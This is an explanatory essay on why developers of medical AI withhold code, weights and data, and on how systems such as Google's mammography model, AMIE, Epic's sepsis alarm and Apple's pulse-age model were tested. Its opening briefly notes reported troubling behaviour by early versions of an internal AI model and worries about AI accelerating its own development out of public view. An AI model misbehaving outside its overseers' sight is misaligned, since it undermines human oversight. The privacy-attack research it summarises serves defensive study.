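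Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless somebody steals or leaks the weights. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. But secrecy does not protect against the model's own behaviour or misuse by the company itself. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its account of Mythos Preview describes troubling things that early versions did before any outsider could use them.

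Outsiders also learn less about a model they cannot use. One researcher at a non-profit called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Interviewees worried most often about power concentrating in a few companies and about AI speeding up its own development out of public view. They disagreed about whether governments should set limits that developers must not cross, but almost all favoured making companies more transparent, which companies can do without publishing weights or algorithms. In 2017, Bostrom had similarly proposed letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

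## Why do developers of medical AI withhold their code?

The argument over AlphaFold 3 repeated one that medical researchers had with Google four years earlier about a system for finding breast cancer. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. Their system examines a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and estimates how likely she is to have cancer. Compared with radiologists' original decisions, it reduced the share of cancers missed by 9.4 percentage points in American data and 2.7 points in British data, and the share of false alarms by 5.7 and 1.2 points. British screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and in a simulation the system cut the second reader's work by 88% without making the overall results meaningfully worse.

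McKinney and colleagues did not publish the code that trained the system. They explained that the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and said that their written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with publicly available software.

### What the critics wanted

In October 2020 *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected to Google's paper, calling it "a promotion of a closed technology". Anshul Kundaje, a co-author, later similarly called the AlphaFold 3 paper an advertisement.

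Google's system combines three neural networks, and the critics checked the paper for six basic training settings for each. Of the 16 settings that applied, the paper omitted eight and left one unclear. For the network that looks for suspicious areas, it gave the batch size and the type of training algorithm, but not the learning rate, how that rate changed, or how long training lasted. It also gave no settings for *augmentation*, the random altering of training images so that the network does not learn irrelevant details. Facebook's researchers had needed test runs to fill a few such gaps in the AlphaZero papers. A team rebuilding the mammography system would have had more to fill and, unlike Facebook's, could not have generated its own training data.

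Haibe-Kains and colleagues also argued that a complete list of settings would not be enough, because a written description leaves out details of a program that can change its results. They wanted Google to publish the training code even if outsiders could not run it, perhaps with a few artificial images to show how the program handles data. They also suggested releasing the trained model. If Google could not share the patients' images, it could publish the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case, so that others could redo the statistics. At the very least, they wrote, some independent investigators should get access to the data to verify the analysis.

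They thought the standard should be higher for medicine than for other research. John Quackenbush of Harvard, one of the group, said in MIT CSAIL's *Op-ed* that doctors need great confidence in a method before they use it on patients. The best-known warning comes from Duke University, where researchers claimed they could choose a cancer patient's chemotherapy from gene activity in the tumour. Two statisticians at another hospital reconstructed the analysis from published data and found elementary mistakes, including mislabelled samples. By the time Duke stopped the trials based on the method in 2010, more than 100 patients had enrolled.

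Google's case was less urgent than Duke's. McKinney and colleagues called their system a proof of concept and promised extensive testing before anyone used it in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes subsequent tests of a later version in the National Health Service. The critics showed that the description of the system was incomplete, which is a weaker finding than that the results were wrong. They do not report trying to rebuild the system and failing.

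### Google's reasons for withholding the code and data

McKinney and six colleagues replied in the same issue. Some of their reasons concern the code, while others concern only the trained model or the patients' data.

| Google's reason | Training code | Weights | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on Google's internal systems | Applies to running it, not to reading it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
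| Much of it has little scientific value | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| It could be an unapproved medical device | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Liability is unsettled | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Medical products must pay for themselves | Applies weakly | Applies | Does not apply |
| It could expose patients | Does not apply | Depends on the model | Applies |
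| Google does not own it | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

Google accepted the criticism about the missing settings and published them in an addendum, with more detail on augmentation. McKinney and colleagues said they had tried to keep the paper readable for clinicians. But a table in the supplement would not have made the paper harder to read, and publishing the settings apparently did Google no harm.

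They defended withholding the code by pointing out that most of their work used programs Google had already released, such as two standard image-recognition networks and an augmentation library. Much of the rest moved data in and out or coordinated training across Google's computers, and they considered this "of scant scientific value" to outsiders.

That fairly describes the code's value to someone looking for a new idea, but not to someone looking for a mistake. Suppose a woman attends screening three times, and her first two sets of mammograms are in the training data and the third is in the test. The system may score better on her than on a stranger because it was trained on her earlier images. A paper can state that the developers kept each woman's images out of one set or the other, but only the data-handling code shows whether the program did so. Facebook's worst mistake in rebuilding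 AlphaZero, giving part of the loss the wrong weight, was also in ordinary code rather than in the method.

The argument about data is stronger. The British mammograms came from OPTIMAM, a database Google had helped to fund. Any researcher can apply to use it, and by October 2020 another group had already published results from it. These are probably the data that matter most for rebuilding the system. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 63,918 of the 76,142 women whose mammograms trained a later version were British, though some of their images may have come from elsewhere.

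Google could not have published the American mammograms, because they belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with Google but not with the public. Without them, outsiders could not check one of the paper's most interesting results, its claim that a system trained in Britain also works in the United States. Publishing the model's predictions and the correct answers, as the critics had suggested, would have helped. McKinney and colleagues did not respond to that suggestion.

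### Releasing a model that doctors could use

Regulators often treat diagnostic software as a medical product in its own right, known as *software as a medical device*. McKinney and colleagues argued that releasing a ready-to-run copy of their model without regulatory oversight could lead to misuse. For example, a hospital could use it on patients without Google's knowledge.

Training code carries no such risk, since nobody can use it for diagnosis until someone has trained a model with it. The danger of releasing the weights was also limited, because using the model requires mammograms, which come from clinics that already answer to regulators. Researchers at New York University had published the weights of their own mammography model in 2019. Google argued against "unrestricted access", but it could have let a few independent investigators run the model under supervision.

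If a doctor follows an AI system's advice and misses a cancer, it may also be unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is liable. A developer can release weights for research only, but a patient who never agreed to the licence may still be able to sue. The law has become somewhat clearer since 2020. New EU rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for harm. They exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would help a university more than Google. Nobody has suggested that a patient could sue because other researchers had read the training code.

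Google's commercial reason was that developing medical technology "must remain a sustainable venture", and McKinney and colleagues compared it with developing drugs and medical hardware. The comparison partly supports their critics, because a drug company normally discloses its molecule in a patent in return for a temporary monopoly, so competitors can study the drug long before they may sell it. Patents on software are often harder to get and defend, so a developer may have more reason for secrecy than a drug company. Still, the commercial reason fits poorly with the claim that the unreleased code was worth little to anyone outside Google. The commercial value was presumably in the weights, which took a lot of data and work to produce.

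### Can a model reveal facts about its patients?

McKinney and colleagues also warned that a model's weights might expose information about the people in its training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had expected this objection and proposed *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one patient's record can change the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Google replied that such protection was still a subject of research and that releasing the model was premature.

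Later research shows that the danger is real for some medical models and depends heavily on what the model produces. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites tests in which image generators trained on medical scans leaked 59% of a small set of blood-vessel images and 33% of a larger set of knee scans. Google's mammography system returns a score and marks suspicious areas, so an attacker can't simply ask it for a patient's image. A more plausible attack is *membership inference*, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a screening system, success might reveal only that a woman had attended screening, as most women in the screening age range do. The harm would be much greater if everyone in the data had the same stigmatised disease.

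Models trained on health records are closer to the image generators, because they can write out a patient's history. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested one trained on coded hospital records of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Given only demographic facts such as a patient's age, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis often enough to count as a leak. Given the first 50 codes in each patient's record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition and was correct for 72% of them. But much of this could be ordinary medical inference, just as a low count of certain immune cells suggests HIV. Membership inference did not work significantly better than chance. The most worrying results were for patients with very rare diagnoses, who are also the easiest to identify.

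In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues found far more leakage from a language model trained on doctors' notes. They further trained an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, then asked it to write notes about individual patients, giving it different amounts of information. Public facts such as age, marital status and occupation revealed almost nothing. But when the model was given the patient's name, date of birth, last appointment, doctor and clinic, 95.9% of the notes it wrote contained passages copied from the training data. An appointment reminder could contain all of that information, so a relative or a billing clerk might have it.

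The model also revealed diagnoses that the prompt did not mention. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

These figures are close to a worst case because the notes still contained names and the team chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording that reveals little, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. A hospital could probably reduce leakage by removing names before training, but might not eliminate it.

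Both groups of researchers attacked the models only by sending them prompts. A company that keeps its weights private but lets the public query the model therefore faces much the same problem, although it can limit requests, filter answers and replace the model when somebody finds a leak. Keeping the model inside one hospital's secure systems gives more protection. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that the law was written mainly for the handling of records and gives little guidance on what models reveal. Under American rules, for example, a hospital can treat records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the rest could identify someone. It is unclear whether the records keep that status once a researcher shows that a model trained on them reproduces them.

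Google's caution about weights was reasonable in 2020, when little of this evidence existed. Later evidence gives more reason to worry about models that write text or generate images than about one that scores mammograms. The training code contains no patient records, so privacy was never a good reason to withhold it.

### MedGemma: a medical model with open weights

Google has since published the weights of several medical models, in a collection that Google (2026) dates to November 2024. The best known is MedGemma, which reads medical text and images. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, give three advantages of open weights over hosted access: developers can run the model on their own hardware, adapt it to their own task, and rely on it not to change without warning. The last matters in medicine because a hospital that has tested one version of a hosted model may end up using another.

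Privacy has thus become a reason to publish. In 2020 Google was worried about the patients whose records had trained the model, whereas Golden and Pilgrim are thinking of the patients whose records a hospital would otherwise have to send to an outside company. Both concerns are legitimate, and one model can raise both. MedGemma's training data included private datasets, and Google relies on having anonymised or de-identified them. In 2020 it had not considered that sufficient reason to share the mammography model.

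Google deals with the device problem through MedGemma's licence. Companies may build commercial products on the model but may not use it for diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*. Whoever turns the model into a medical product has to get it approved. Google could have offered the mammography model on similar terms, though that model was closer to a finished product because it gives a verdict on a specific disease.

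### AMIE: a medical system that Google keeps private

Google has not released AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) attributes the decision to withhold its code and weights to "the safety implications of unmonitored use", and *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) repeats this. By May 2025, in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), AMIE ran on a Gemini model that anyone could already use through Google's servers. The team still withheld the code and the prompts (the written instructions that tell the model how to behave), citing Google's internal tooling and, "more importantly", safety. None of these statements includes the need to make money, which Google mentioned in 2020. Later versions of AMIE also run on Gemini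 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two newer Gemini models for a version that holds consultations by video.

The safety reason applies more strongly to AMIE than to the mammography system. If AMIE were released, anyone with a computer could consult it at home, and patients cannot always tell good medical advice from bad. When Brodeur and colleagues tried it on 100 patients at a Boston clinic, a doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With a sample that small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, whereas a public release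 would have no such filter and no doctor watching.

However, the version of AMIE in Boston was Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional medical training, and people can already ask Gemini about their symptoms. The marginal risk therefore depends on how much AMIE's prompts and program add. The later version of the disease-management paper in *Nature*, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, suggests that they add less as the underlying models improve. AMIE's program made an older Gemini model better at taking a patient's history, but made little or no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulated conversations. On questions about medication, several newer public models did about as well as the AMIE system built on the older Gemini model, although the researchers gave those models the drug labels and AMIE had to find them.

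The *Nature* version also discloses more than the safety argument might suggest. Its supplement describes the prompts and includes all 120 test cases with AMIE's answers, which is close to what Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for in 2020. The doctors' answers are available for only two cases, though, so outsiders can judge AMIE's advice but cannot recheck the finding that it matched or beat the doctors.

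Google has even published the code for a demonstration in which MedGemma gathers information from a patient before an appointment, roughly as AMIE did in Boston. The demonstration is much simpler than AMIE, and Google says MedGemma's output should not directly guide anyone's care. But a developer who wanted to build an unmonitored medical chatbot could start from this code.

Commercial interest may explain at least as well as safety does why Google released MedGemma's weights but not AMIE's. MedGemma is adapted from Gemma 3, whose weights Google had already published. Early versions of AMIE were adapted from PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5, which Google offered only as hosted models, so releasing AMIE's weights would have given competitors a version of a commercial product. Google has not given this reason, and it would not justify withholding the prompts, which contain none of Gemini's weights.

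## How do withheld medical systems fare when outsiders test them?

Google's decision to withhold AMIE and its mammography code is ordinary in medical AI, where most developers publish results without the code, weights or data behind them. Other researchers can still test such a system if their hospital has bought it, by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, as they did with a sepsis alarm from the software company Epic. Without a copy, they can only try to get the same result from other data, as they did with Apple's claim that its watch can estimate a person's age. British hospitals tested Google's mammography system together with Google.

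### How often developers share

*Artificial intelligence for mechanical ventilation* (2021) reviewed 95 studies that applied AI to patients on ventilators. Of these, 87% did not provide their code and 85% did not make their data available. The reviewers also asked for the material behind 54 recent studies, and got code from 10 authors and data from 12. They judged 85 of the 95 studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed the data. Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite the review in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, but they mistakenly apply its percentages to 1,342 studies of AI in critical care. That was the number of search results the reviewers started from.

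The 87% therefore covers one small field up to early 2021, but reviews of other fields have found similar rates. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) shared at least part of their code, counting offers to send it on request. The rate was 15.8% for studies published from 2017 to 2023, which leaves 19% for later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of AI for cervical cancer, found available code for only 6 of 153 studies. By comparison, 69% of experimental papers at the leading AI conferences had public code in 2024.

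Researchers share models more often when sharing is easy. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that other people could use 88 of 120 regression models but only 13 of 113 deep-learning models. A regression model is usually a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, so a paper can print the whole model in a small table. A deep neural network has millions of weights, which researchers have to upload separately.

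Journals can make a difference too. *Radiology* was the only journal in that study to require authors to disclose code, and 14 of its 21 deep-learning papers did so. Only 2 shared the weights, which the journal did not require. The sample is small and a third of the papers apparently did not comply, but AI conferences seem to have had less success with their checklists. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for medical prediction models, is more like those checklists. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* says that it encourages authors to report whether their analysis code is available, which they can do by stating that it is unavailable.

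In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a device from the Korean company VUNO that warns intensive-care staff that a patient's heart may stop. Korea's regulator has approved the device. The paper, published in November, states that its weights and preprocessing are "proprietary to the manufacturer and are not publicly available". The trial's protocol and full report are also confidential. Other researchers may ask for the code that calculated the statistics, and for the patient data if the hospitals agree. With those they could recheck the calculations, but they could not run the device on other patients.

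Two of the paper's five authors work for VUNO. The team carried out an *external validation*, testing the device on 30,487 admissions to a second Korean hospital that played no part in building the model. The AUROC was 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But about three-quarters of the "arrests" in that hospital were deaths without any attempt at resuscitation, some of them probably after doctors had stopped treatment. For patients whom doctors tried to resuscitate, the AUROC was 0.87, still much better than the 0.72 of a standard bedside score. Gim and colleagues report both of the device's AUROCs, but anyone who wants to test it with a third definition of arrest has to ask VUNO.

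### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, added a sepsis alarm to its software. The alarm continually scores each hospital patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals had installed it before anyone published a large independent test.

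In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their hospital was an Epic customer, so they needed neither the code nor the company's help. They compared the model's scores with patients' records for 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds of the total.

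Many of the 843 didn't need an alarm, because their doctors had already started treatment. Wong's team found that the model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time. That is 38 alarms for each patient the model might have helped. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that a hospital has to tune the alarm to its own patients before using it, and that the Michigan researchers had not taken this into account. It also said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the model's full formula.

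Tuning might have reduced the false alarms, but changing the threshold cannot raise the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients regardless of threshold, and the ranking was poor. Epic's second point is fairer. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression with fixed coefficients, which Epic could easily have published in a paper. But a hospital could not tell from the formula how often the alarm would be right. That required a test on real patients, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly install such tools without one.

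*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that hospitals other than Michigan's have measured AUROCs for version 1 from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. Patients and definitions of sepsis differ between hospitals, and so do the methods researchers use. The alarm produces a new score many times a day, and some studies judge every score while others take the highest score of each patient's stay. As Gim and colleagues point out about their own device, the second method catches more cases the longer people stay in hospital, because a single high score at any time counts as a success. A company and its critics can therefore report quite different figures for the same model without either having made a mistake.

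Epic released version 2 in November 2022, replacing the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. Researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and measured AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Even the lowest is close to the best result for version 1, so the model has probably improved, although the studies used different patients and methods. But staff received many alarms, and only a small share were correct.

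A model can have a high AUROC even if only a small share of its alarms are correct, because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else, which fits an AUROC of about 0.9. The model would correctly flag 40 patients and wrongly flag about 143, so roughly one alarm in five would be right.

Each copy of version 2 has learned its own weights, so an outside test at one hospital shows less about the others than it did with version 1. Every hospital with version 1 had the same weights, and a failure in Michigan was a warning to all of them, even if the alarm worked better elsewhere. Version 2's results varied a lot between the four health systems, and the researchers advise every hospital to test its own copy. Publishing the weights from one hospital would not help another much, but it might help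 if Epic published the code and settings used to train each copy.

### Apple and the age of a pulse

An Apple Watch shines light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which changes as blood pulses through the vessels. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse, so the signal contains some information about the wearer's age.

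In 2024, Apple's researchers reported a model that estimated age with an average error of 3.2 years, using recordings from a study of about 141,000 volunteers. In later papers, the company reported errors of 2.9 years from the pulse alone and 2.5 years with added data on behaviour. Other groups had mostly achieved errors of seven to ten years. Apple released code and artificial data with one of the later papers, but not the trained models or the real recordings.

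Karpurapu and colleagues could not test Apple's model, so they tested whether researchers could build something similar with data that others can also use. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, has finger-pulse recordings from 170,624 people at their first visit. The team first looked at a standard measure of arterial stiffness. Its median rises from about 7.3 metres per second at age 40 to 9.9 at age 70, but people of the same age differ widely. A quarter of 40-year-olds have stiffer arteries than the typical 50-year-old. The team then trained two kinds of neural network on the pulse recordings.

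| Method | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average age for everyone | 6.98 |
| Arterial stiffness, best version | 6.78 |
| Smaller neural network | 5.97 |
| Larger neural network | 5.24 |

The team concluded that Apple's accuracy may not be biologically plausible. It called its own result "only marginally better" than guessing the average age, but this undersells the result, since the larger network's error was a quarter lower than guessing and it explained about 36% of the variation in age. A single pulse therefore carries a fair amount of information about age, though far too little to estimate it to within three years.

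The test data also differed from Apple's. The Biobank stores one pulse per person, taken from a finger at rest and described by 100 numbers, while Apple's volunteers wore their watches for up to three years. Long recordings show how fast the heart beats, how much the interval between beats varies (which tends to fall with age) and how both change during sleep and exercise. Many recordings of one person also let a model average out noise. The Biobank data has none of this, so no network could have learned it there.

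The other two differences make Apple's claim harder to explain. A finger usually gives a cleaner signal than a wrist. The Biobank volunteers were about 40 to 70 years old, while Apple's were 18 and over with no upper limit, and a small average error is usually harder to achieve when ages vary more. Karpurapu and colleagues acknowledge all these differences but do not believe they could account for the gap. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish that because it did not measure the effect of longer recordings.

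Some public collections have longer recordings. One American sleep study recorded the pulses of about 2,000 people throughout the night. A test on those recordings would be much smaller than Apple's but fairer in recording length, which probably matters most.

If Apple's figure is wrong, the most likely cause is a data-handling mistake, such as including recordings from the same person in both the training and test data. There is no evidence that Apple made this mistake. Outsiders could use Apple's code to help rule it out only if they could also see how the company divided the real recordings.

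The team chose age partly as a stand-in for Apple's more important claim that the watch detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. No public collection of pulse recordings is large enough to check that claim, and the team argued that if the age claim failed, people would have reason to doubt the other one. This inference seems weak, because the same paper calls the two "totally different problems", and there is direct evidence about the heartbeat alarm. In a study that Apple paid for, Stanford researchers followed 419,297 wearers. When the watch sent an alert while a wearer also had a medical heart monitor on, the monitor confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

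The team's other, stronger objection to Apple's heart results is that atrial fibrillation is easy to detect in clean recordings, so a company can get impressive accuracy by leaving out the noisy ones. In an independent test of the watch's electrocardiogram, which is separate from its pulse alarm, the watch could not classify 27.9% of the recordings. Anyone can buy the watch and test what it reports, but the age estimate is a research result that is not sold as a product.

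### Google's mammography system in the NHS

In March 2026 Google and its British partners published two large tests of an updated version of the mammography system in *Nature Cancer*. McKinney and colleagues had promised tests of this kind. According to Imperial College London, one of the partners, the team in the first test ran the system on old mammograms from 125,000 women at five NHS screening services and analysed 115,973 of them. The team knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the 39 months after the scan.

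The system flagged 54.1% of cancers (its *sensitivity*), against 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women (its *specificity*), against 95.2% for the reader. The sensitivities look low because the count of cancers includes those that appeared between screenings or at the next one three years later, many of which were hard or impossible to see at the time.

The first reader found 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women and the system found 9.33. Dividing either figure by the corresponding sensitivity gives a total of about 17.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

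| Per 1,000 women screened | First human reader | Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cancers missed | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| Healthy women flagged | 47 | 56 |

The system found about two more cancers per 1,000 women and wrongly flagged about nine more healthy women, roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. In the 2020 paper, it had done better than the British readers' original decisions on both measures. Part of the difference may come from the threshold for flagging a case, since a lower threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. According to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the team set this threshold separately for each screening service.

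Most of these false alarms would never reach a patient. When the two people who read a British mammogram disagree, or at some centres whenever either of them is worried, a further pair of readers decides, in a step called *arbitration*. The second test, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examines this step. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from two London centres. The first two opinions came from two people in some cases, and from one person and Google's system in others.

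Before arbitration, the system seemed able to find cancers early. The first reader and the system together flagged 32% of the cancers that would appear between screenings, while two human readers flagged 15%. After arbitration the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%, because the arbitrating readers had rejected most of the early warnings. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% without it, or about 0.2 more cancers found per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The team concluded that using the system as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

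The readers had reasons for overruling the system. It flagged far more healthy women than women with cancer, and the readers overruled 74% of its false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The team knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. The system doesn't compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, as the readers do, and it showed them boxes around suspicious areas without a measure of confidence. Releasing the code would not have changed what the readers saw on their screens, but a better explanation of each warning might have.

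The saving in work is the claimed benefit that has held up fairly well. The system halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Counting an arbitration as five times the work of a single reading, the team estimated that total reading time fell by about 40%, close to the 44% or so implied by Google's 2020 simulation. The new estimate excludes the 8.7% of women whose scans the system could not read, for example because they had breast implants. They would still need two human readers.

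The researchers also found a possible weakness on images from Siemens machines, which an average score would have hidden. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the system's training images but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. On Siemens images, the system's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of two human readers. The difference could be due to chance, since it is based on only 35 cancers, but hospitals with Siemens machines would want to know about it. The researchers could look for this problem because they knew what the training data contained. Google could disclose the same information about any of its medical systems without publishing the data.

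These tests were only partly independent. Google employees co-wrote the second paper, although a public body funded the study and NHS hospitals led it. Google had used 10,000 cases from each London centre to set the threshold, as it would before a real installation. One of the two centres had also supplied some of the system's training images. The team replaced the women in those images with others, so no test patient was in the training data, but the system had still been trained on images from that centre's machines and other patients. By a strict definition, the test at that centre was not an external validation.

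Other researchers can recheck more of this work than they could in 2020. The paper's supplement contains the derived data behind its main findings. The mammograms again came from OPTIMAM, and applications to use them take 2 to 12 weeks.

Both studies used old mammograms, so no woman's care depended on the result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a British test of a different company's commercial system in live use. Human readers worked as usual, and the system then flagged 1,345 women, 12.4% of the total, for another look. The readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers, about one per 1,000 women screened. The additional checks added to the readers' workload, though most took no longer than an ordinary reading. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the system would have flagged 896 women and still found 10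 of the 11 cancers.

### Do open medical models do better?

Outsiders should find an open model easier to test, because they do not have to buy it or ask for permission. If the weights are public, they can also study why the model works, which was not possible with Apple's model.

Mirai estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram, and its developers at MIT have shared it with other researchers. A group including Cynthia Rudin of Duke University kept the first part of Mirai's network and replaced the rest with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. The simplified model predicted cancer nearly as well as the original. This suggests that Mirai relies largely on differences between the two breasts, which a radiologist can judge by eye.

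But access to patients' data remained the main obstacle to testing Mirai, even with open weights. Community Jameel's *‘It’s going to set the bar pretty high’* reports that a hospital in Taiwan could not let its records leave the building, so Adam Yala, one of Mirai's developers, flew to Taipei and ran the model on a machine there. At Emory University in the United States, Mirai performed similarly for women of different races, which matters because Black women there are considerably more likely to die of breast cancer. Mirai's developers did much of this testing themselves, as VUNO did with its device.

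Outsiders can also find errors when they have access to the data. During the pandemic, many groups trained networks on public images to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington used the same kinds of public data to show that such networks often relied on clues to where an image came from, such as text markers, and so did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A similar mistake might explain a surprisingly good result like Apple's.

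However, closed systems are not always tested less. The paper on sepsis definitions cites six independent evaluations of version 1 of Epic's sepsis alarm, probably more than most open medical models have had. Hundreds of hospitals used the alarm, so many researchers had the scores and a reason to check them. Wide use may matter as much as openness in getting a system tested, but these tests usually come after patients have been exposed to its mistakes.

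Some of the strongest evidence of benefit to patients also comes from a closed product. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening with a commercial AI system, and they did not need the system's code to test it. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer scan readings in the AI group. A later analysis found that the AI group did not have more cancers appearing between screenings.

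Other failures happen outside the model. Karpurapu and colleagues cite a Philips heart-monitoring service that failed to pass alerts about dangerous heart rhythms to medical staff, which contributed to two deaths and 109 injuries. Outsiders who had only the model's weights would not have noticed this failure. They would have needed to see the surrounding software or test the whole service.

These cases differ in too many other ways to show whether open medical models are safer or get more testing. A fairer comparison could start with the 113 deep-learning models in the radiology review, 13 of which their authors had shared, and check how many shared and unshared models outsiders later tested and what they found. Even then, developers who share a model may be more confident that it works, so shared models that do well in outside tests might have done well even if withheld.

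## Can a system be checked without releasing its code?

A system can be checked without publishing its code. Researchers in Michigan, for example, showed that Epic's sepsis alarm worked poorly without using its code. Regulators can review a system, developers can publish facts about it, hospitals can try it on their own patients, and outside experts can test or inspect it. Each group has different information, so they catch different mistakes.

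### Review by a medical regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or heart signals. Before selling such software, a company usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as a product already on the market. FDA reviewers see a description of the software, a risk analysis and the company's test results, while the public gets only a summary. Reviewers do not normally receive the source code, and they generally rely on the company's tests instead of running their own.

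Karpurapu and colleagues point out that Apple reported extensive results about its watch to the FDA, but that independent researchers can't use the data behind them. Reviewers could ask Apple how many people it had tested and which recordings it had left out. They would have found it harder to spot a mistake that Apple had not noticed, such as a program that put the same person in both the training and the test data, because Apple's report would describe the study Apple believed it had run.

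AI software also changes after review. The FDA lets companies describe planned updates in their application and make them later without applying again, so a hospital may end up with a version that reviewers never saw results for.

The law exempts some decision-support software from FDA review, and FDA guidance from January 2026 explains which. The software must be for health professionals, since software that advises patients directly is a device. It may use facts such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result, but it may not analyse images or continuous signals. It must support professionals' judgement without replacing it, and let them check the basis of each recommendation for themselves.

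Google's mammography system counts as a medical device under FDA rules because it analyses images. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that people making urgent decisions have little time to check a recommendation and are more likely to trust the computer too much. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alarm should need FDA review, although Epic's spread to hundreds of hospitals without it.

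However, new FDA guidance lets companies sell more products without review, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The National Law Review adds that the FDA removed most of the wording that had automatically made time-critical software a device, but left some in, possibly by oversight. Developers of urgent alarms may therefore be unsure whether their software counts as a device.

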